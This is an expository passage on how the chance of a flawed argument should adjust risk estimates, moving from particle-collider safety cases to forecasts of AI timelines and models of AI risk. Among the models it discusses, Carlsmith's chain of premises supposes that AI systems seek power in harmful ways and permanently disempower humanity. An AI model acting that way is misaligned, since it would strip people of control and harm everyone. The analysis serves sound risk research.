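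Most reports probably have more than a one in a thousand chance of containing a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and some seriously flawed papers would still escape retraction. Estimates of catastrophic risk may be flawed more often. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 claims about the probability of existential hazards. Two sets of researchers had used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million, so at least one must be badly wrong.

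To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

The theory is the general background knowledge, and the model applies it to the case at hand. Both need only be accurate enough for the purpose, so Newton's mechanics is good enough for predicting an asteroid's path. Theory, model and calculation have each failed in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because physicists did not yet know that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial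 units where another expected metric.

Ord and colleagues find the usual distinction between model and parameter uncertainty too crude because it leaves out calculation mistakes and failures of the background theory. Kelvin could not have included radioactive heating in a list of candidate models, and the NASA error was in neither the structure nor the inputs as the modellers understood them.

### Two colliders

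Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a test case. Critics feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might destroy the Earth by creating a black hole or by producing "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. Kent (2004) had already argued in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that the published limits on the RHIC risk were not small, given what was at stake. One team had put the probability of catastrophe below one in 5,000 under one set of assumptions and called this a comfortable margin. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the team changed the figure to one in 50,000 after Kent's criticism.

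Another analysis put the risk from strange matter below two in a billion per year of operation, using an argument of about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.9999³⁰, or about 0.3%. That is more than a million times the estimated risk, but it must still be multiplied by P(X|not A) to get the chance of disaster. The calculation also treats every step as essential. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) warns that such calculations penalize thorough arguments, since every added claim lowers the calculated confidence.

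The RHIC safety case did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence, because nobody would be here to observe it if it had been destroyed. Their corrected limit on the risk was one in a trillion per year, lower than the two in a billion from the earlier analysis, so the flaw did not mean that the collider was dangerous.

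For the LHC, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable loss. Destroying the Earth would have killed the 6.5 billion people then alive. If society accepts at most 1,000 expected deaths, the probability of disaster, P(X), can't exceed 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 in 10 million. If the safety argument has only a one in 10,000 chance of a serious flaw, the probability of disaster given such a flaw, P(X|not A), must be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume this without a substantial argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word.

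A lower figure for P(X|A) would not have answered their objection. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano, a co-author of the main study of black holes at the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference. If there is any realistic chance that the argument is flawed, 10⁻⁴⁰ and 10⁻²⁰ give almost the same P(X).

### Objections to the formula

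The most serious difficulty is that P(X|not A) is almost impossible to know, as Ord and colleagues accept. A flaw could be anything from a misplaced decimal point to a false theory of gravity, and most flaws in a safety argument don't change how safe the thing being assessed is.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) offer a partial answer from safety engineering in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*. They use the same formula for systems such as new aircraft, but replace the unknown probability with a fallback limit, a level of risk that the assessors are sure the system does not exceed even if their main claim is wrong. If the assessors are 99% confident that the risk of an accident is at most one in a billion per flight, and the fallback is one in 1,000, the overall limit is about one in 100,000. Bishop and colleagues add that when safety claims are wrong, they usually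 do not seem to be very dangerously wrong.

When a safety claim may be wrong, evidence that limits the risk in that case can be more useful than a stronger claim. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) imagines that 90% of new airliner models have an accident risk of at most one in 10 million per flight, and that the other 10% have a risk of one in 100. A passenger on a new model then faces a risk of up to about one in 1,000. If separate evidence showed that the bad models had a risk of at most one in 10,000, this limit would fall to about one in 100,000. Making the good models ten times safer would hardly lower the original limit.

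A record of accident-free use also helps. Bishop and colleagues start with 80% confidence that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses. After 1,000 uses without an accident, they can justify an upper limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of failure per use, even allowing for the 20% doubt. This works for aircraft, but a clean record is much weaker evidence against a disaster that would kill everyone because, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out, anyone alive to check the record would find no such disaster in it, however likely one was.

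Doubt about an argument will almost always raise a probability estimate of one in a billion, because the estimate has almost no room to fall and practically any value of P(X|not A) will be higher. Ord and colleagues point out that doubt will lower estimates close to certainty. For the net benefit of an exercise prescription, by contrast, it is reasonable to assume that doubt could just as well lower the estimate as raise it, which is why Strong and colleagues centred their terms on zero.

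Another objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that, without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. This reply is less helpful when someone proposes a far-fetched mechanism that applies to only one of the options. The formula then gives no cut-off, and the decision again depends on a judgement about P(X|not A). *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses this worry under its usual name, Pascal's mugging, and notes that it does not apply when the claimed probabilities are far from tiny.

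The argument of *Probing the Improbable* might itself be flawed. Ord and colleagues suppose, very pessimistically, a 90% chance that readers should take reports at face value after all. In their example, the estimate is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in 10 million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure of one in a billion.

### Making a flaw less likely

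Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations independently and estimating the same risk from different theories and models. If an argument also predicts smaller and more common accidents, researchers can compare those predictions with the record of past accidents. To counter bias, one team can try to assess the risk objectively while an opposing team tries to show that the danger is real. The teams can criticize each other's work over several rounds.

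The study of black holes at the LHC shows how separate arguments can support one another, with each later argument mattering only if the earlier ones fail. Its first argument is that several physical theories imply such black holes would decay almost at once. If they did not decay, they would probably be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

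Two independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a flaw, would both be flawed only one time in a million. Ord and colleagues think their remedies could often reduce the probability of error by several orders of magnitude. That may be too hopeful, because arguments about the same system tend to share assumptions. Littlewood and Wright analysed an idealized safety system in *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (2007). In a reasonably plausible example, adding a second, different kind of argument cut the doubt to a third of its earlier level. In some cases, a second argument that entirely supported the claim lowered confidence in it, though Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether this happens with real experts.

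### Which estimates the correction changes

The chance of a flaw matters most when the reported probability is tiny. The top row of the table is Ord and colleagues' example. The other rows use made-up values and apply the same formula to a reported probability of 10%.

| Reported probability | Chance that the argument is flawed | Probability if it is flawed | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
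| One in a billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | About one in a million |
| 10% | 0.1% | 50% | 10.04% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 22% |
| 10% | 30% | 1% | 7.3% |

A small chance of a flaw in the argument hardly changes a risk estimate of 10%, but a large chance can raise or lower it considerably. With moderate estimates, it is therefore worth asking both how likely the argument is to fail and what the risk would be if it did.

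Some tiny probabilities don't need an allowance for such errors. The chance that a particular lottery ticket wins may be below one in a million, but even if the calculation is wrong, the ticket is still one among millions, so P(X|not A) is tiny too. The stakes also have to justify the effort. An extra one in a million chance of a house fire is not worth further analysis, but the same increase in the risk of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths.

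## Checking models of AI timelines and AI risk

Models of AI timelines forecast when AI systems will reach some level of ability, and models of AI risk estimate how likely those systems are to cause a catastrophe. People use the dates from timelines models to decide on careers, safety research and regulation, although these models are not decision models because they do not compare options. Structure matters here, as in the defibrillator model, because a few years of data have to support conclusions about a period that nobody has observed.

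The *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI taking over AI research during 2027. The accompanying *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when an AI company will have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and cheaper. One of its two methods extends a trend in the time horizon, a measure from METR, an organization that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled person takes. The forecast starts in March 2025 with a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success.

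### Two curves from one trend

The main structural choice is the shape of the trend. On an exponential curve, every doubling of the time horizon takes as long as the one before. Lifland and Jurkovic also considered a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. Their central estimate for the first doubling was 4.5 months, so n doublings take 4.5n months on the constant curve. On the shrinking curve they take:

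4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The table counts 2,000 hours as a year of work.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months, constant curve | Months, shrinking curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| 10 | 256 hours, or about 1.5 months of work | 45 | 29 |
| 16.3 | 10 years of work | 73 | 37 |
| 20 | 131 years of work | 90 | 40 |

The shrinking curve never takes more than 45 months, because 0.9ⁿ approaches zero, so it reaches every horizon by December 2028. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, and Lifland thought ten years. The choice of curve moves the date by 16 months with Jurkovic's figure and by three years with Lifland's, before the model's other adjustments are applied, such as the speed-up from using AI in AI research.

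Both forecasters averaged the curves using weights they chose by judgement. Lifland gave 45% each to the curve with a constant doubling time and the curve with a shrinking one, while Jurkovic gave them 50% and 40%. Both gave the remaining 10% to a curve on which doublings slow down.

Early data can hardly separate the two curves. They reach the fifth doubling four months apart, and a constant doubling time of 3.7 months, which is within Lifland and Jurkovic's 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months, would reach it on the same date as the shrinking curve. The length of successive doublings is better evidence, since on the shrinking curve the fifth takes 3.0 months and the tenth takes 1.7. But the tenth would end in August 2027, when the AI would already meet Jurkovic's requirement, so the clearest evidence might arrive too late to help.

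Measured horizons have been growing faster. The newsletter Understanding AI lists 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The average doubling times between these models are about six, four and three months. These figures count against a single constant doubling time since 2023, but a one-time switch from a slow constant trend to a faster one would fit them about as well as a steadily shrinking doubling time.

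### The dispute over the shrinking curve

In June 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model after working through its code. On the model's shrinking curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. The date at which the horizon becomes infinite depends only on the first doubling time and this 10%, which the original model treated as exact, so the initial horizon had strangely little influence. When another reader lowered it from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035.

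The critic also fitted two faster-than-exponential formulas to METR's data. Both fitted closely, but by 2030 one gave an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of only a few months. With 11 data points, the critic could not choose between them based on fit.

The remaining argument for shrinkage is conceptual. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that moving from one-month to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than moving from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic doubted this, especially for systems that learn from examples, because examples of short tasks are much more common.

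Some of the objections concerned mismatches between the model's description and its code. Its "exponential" case also grew faster than exponentially, because the code added a speed-up from AI-assisted research to every case. The second method supposedly started from a curve fitted to scores on a research-engineering benchmark, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters chose by judgement.

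The forecasters conceded several mistakes, paid the critic a $500 bounty and agreed that their choice of formula was fairly arbitrary. They still considered a superhuman coder by 2027 a serious possibility, and thought that even someone very confident that doubling times would not shrink on their own should give it a chance above 10%. They argued that a useful forecast has to include important factors even when there is little data on them, and that publishing the "least bad" model lets others improve on it. Lifland had already moved his medians from 2027 and 2028 to 2029 and 2030 in an update.

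Another writer accepted much of the technical criticism but defended acting on the forecast. Someone who ignores a flawed model still acts on some other model, usually an unstated one, and the best plan for short timelines may differ so much from the best plan for long ones that no plan suits both. This is a good argument for considering short timelines, but it does not show that the model deserves more weight than the intuitions behind its inputs. When forecasters choose both the curve and the numbers by judgement, the simulation shows what their judgements imply but adds little independent evidence.

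In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic disclosed a calculation error that comparing alternative curves would not have revealed. The code was meant to speed up AI progress gradually as systems approached the superhuman coder milestone. In their example, the speed-up halfway to that milestone should have been 1.87 times, but the code produced 3.06. The bug shifted the median forecast by about nine months.

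### A successor with three anchors

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the original that December. It put full automation of coding three to five years later than the original had, in significant part because it assumed AI would speed up research less before that point. Its main milestone is the automated coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

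The rate at which doublings get easier was now an uncertain input, but the forecast still depended heavily on it. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing that input alone could move the forecast date for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative model has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model.

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to estimate how capable an automated coder must be. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company. The other uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. In its simplest form, the uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a constant rate. Kokotajlo's central estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and an uplift of 20 for the automated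 coder:

months needed = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21

That gives May 2028. The forecasters preferred uplift to time horizons because they were less uncertain about how much uplift an automated coder requires. Each forecaster then chose weights for the three methods, and the model combined the results.

The three methods gave similar dates, which Lifland and colleagues took as somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three methods feed into the same model of computing power and research, and the same people chose the inputs for each. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that existing views may have influenced those choices, and that Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift inputs.

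The dates also moved a good deal. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and by August it was November 2027. Lifland's August median was January 2030, with an 80% interval from June 2027 to October 2070, and Halstead's was January 2029.

### Room for what the models leave out

Forecasters used judgement to weight model structures well before *AI 2027*. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train an AI with effects comparable to the industrial revolution. Her report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, gave six estimates of the computation this training would require.

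| Basis of the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computation by a human brain from birth to adulthood | 5% |
| Neural network trained on short tasks | 20% |
| Neural network trained on medium-length tasks | 30% |
| Neural network trained on long tasks | 15% |
| Network with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10% |
| Computation over the whole of evolution | 10% |

Cotra's weights add up to 90%, and she kept the other 10% for the possibility that none of the six was right. In the terms used for model averaging, she treated her candidates as an open set. Her median was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. The 10% reserve could not correct an error shared by all six estimates, such as a wrong forecast of how fast computing would get cheaper.

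The second method in the April 2025 model included a similar allowance. After estimating the time needed to overcome six specific obstacles, Lifland and Jurkovic added a delay for "unknown unknowns". Lifland's median for this delay was 5.5 months, with an 80% interval of 1 to 30 months. The delay works as a discrepancy term, but it could never be negative, so unknown factors could only push the date back.

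Both forecasters also published overall forecasts alongside the model's output. Lifland's overall median for the superhuman coder was 2030, compared with 2027 and 2028 from the two methods. In August 2026 he again moved the successor model's dates later to allow for mistakes in it, but he moved them by less because the team had tested it more thoroughly. Halstead thought the model was too confident, and the AI Futures Project reports that he lowered its probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier by one month. An earlier comparison by the AI Futures Project attributes the largest difference between Kokotajlo and Lifland, apart from the explicit inputs, to intuition about where progress in coding agents leads.

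### Evidence from inside a laboratory

In November 2026 new evidence surprised all three forecasters. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

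Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher, an AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff, to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo had previously seen only a 50% chance of one arriving before 2029.

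To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated runs that matched METR's estimate of 1.7. The median date in those runs is February 2027, while simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Filtering the runs makes sense if the model's structure was right and only the inputs were off. If the structure was wrong, the remaining runs match the estimate because of unusual inputs, and their later predictions may be no better than before. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of the model's error but reached no strong conclusions.

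METR's estimate favours model structures in which AI speeds up research well before it can do all of it. The AI Futures Project had reduced this effect in December 2025. The size of the effect is still uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main estimate of 1.9 times the earlier rate, a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across analysis choices, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

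The estimate leaves open what happens after AI automates AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that in the AI Futures Model, the step from there to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything is just one more research milestone. People who expect slow progress usually reject this assumption because they think AI will need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also names computing power for experiments as a likely cause of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thinks the new forecasts move in the right direction but puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

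It is also unclear whether time horizons measured on tests apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or nearly two years on the curve with a constant doubling time. Yet Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that horizons are already growing faster than exponentially on software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI can keep finding and fixing its mistakes. Both could be right about different kinds of task. Health economists have the same difficulty when a model uses tumour growth in place of survival.

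The forecasters' record shows that these models can err in either direction. *AI 2027* predicted too fast a pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that its quantitative measures had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. The successor model's forecast of AI's contribution to research then proved too slow. In August Lifland was glad he had moved the original model's dates later, but by November he expected a more demanding milestone in 2027. An allowance for unknown errors in these models should therefore widen the range in both directions.

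### A chain of premises or many routes

Structure can matter even more in models of AI risk, because there is no data from past AI catastrophes to fit them to. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises about the period to 2070, each conditional on the premises before it.

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans strategically and has advanced abilities | 65% |
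| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Making such systems safe is much harder than making unsafe ones that are still attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to above 10%. Splitting the argument into premises makes it easy to see which one causes a disagreement. But the estimate covers only disasters in which every premise holds, and each added premise lowers the product unless its probability is 100%.

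Nate Soares argued for the reverse structure in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022), in which a good outcome requires many things to go right and any one of many failures is enough for disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that six independent routes to disaster each have a 10% probability. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. If a single cause, such as careless development, made all six happen together or not at all, the chance would be only 10%. A model of separate routes therefore needs estimates of how closely they are linked, just as a chain needs probabilities that are conditional on the earlier premises. A modeller can combine the two structures by giving each route its own chain, but the model would still omit routes nobody has thought of.

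In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), the health economist Alex Froolow applied his field's methods to Carlsmith's chain. He replaced the single probabilities with distributions based on a survey and got a headline risk of about 1.6%. This deals with parameter uncertainty, since the chain stays the same, and the result depends on how one summarizes the distribution. In an invented chain of two independent premises, each equally likely to have a probability of 1% or 99%, the risk is below 1% in three of the four combinations and 98% in the fourth. The median risk is about 1%, but the mean is 25%, the same as if both premises had a probability of 50%. Someone who wants to minimize expected deaths needs the mean. The spread is still useful because it shows how much one could gain by finding out which combination is real.

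### Doubting a forecast and doubting a safety report

Ord and colleagues' formula for a possibly flawed argument applies to both kinds of model. The numbers in the next two examples are invented. Suppose a timelines model gives a 90% probability that some milestone arrives by a certain date. There is a 60% chance that the model is sound, and if it is not, other evidence suggests a probability of 30%:

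P(X) = (0.9 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.66

Doubt lowers this forecast by 24 percentage points, but the milestone is still more likely than not.

Now suppose a company's safety report puts the risk of a catastrophe from a new system at one in 10,000. There is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and the risk is 1% if it is:

P(X) = (0.0001 × 0.95) + (0.01 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0006

The risk is about six in 10,000, and more than four-fifths of it comes from the chance of a flaw. As with Strigini's airliners, limiting the damage a misjudged system could do would help most. If such measures reduced the 1% to 0.1%, the total risk would fall to about 1.5 in 10,000.

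Outside reviews give some idea of how often such arguments fail. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. METR's November estimate suggests that this structural omission was important.

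A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR used a private version of the report and extensive internal data, so a reader of the public version has less evidence for judging whether the argument is sound.
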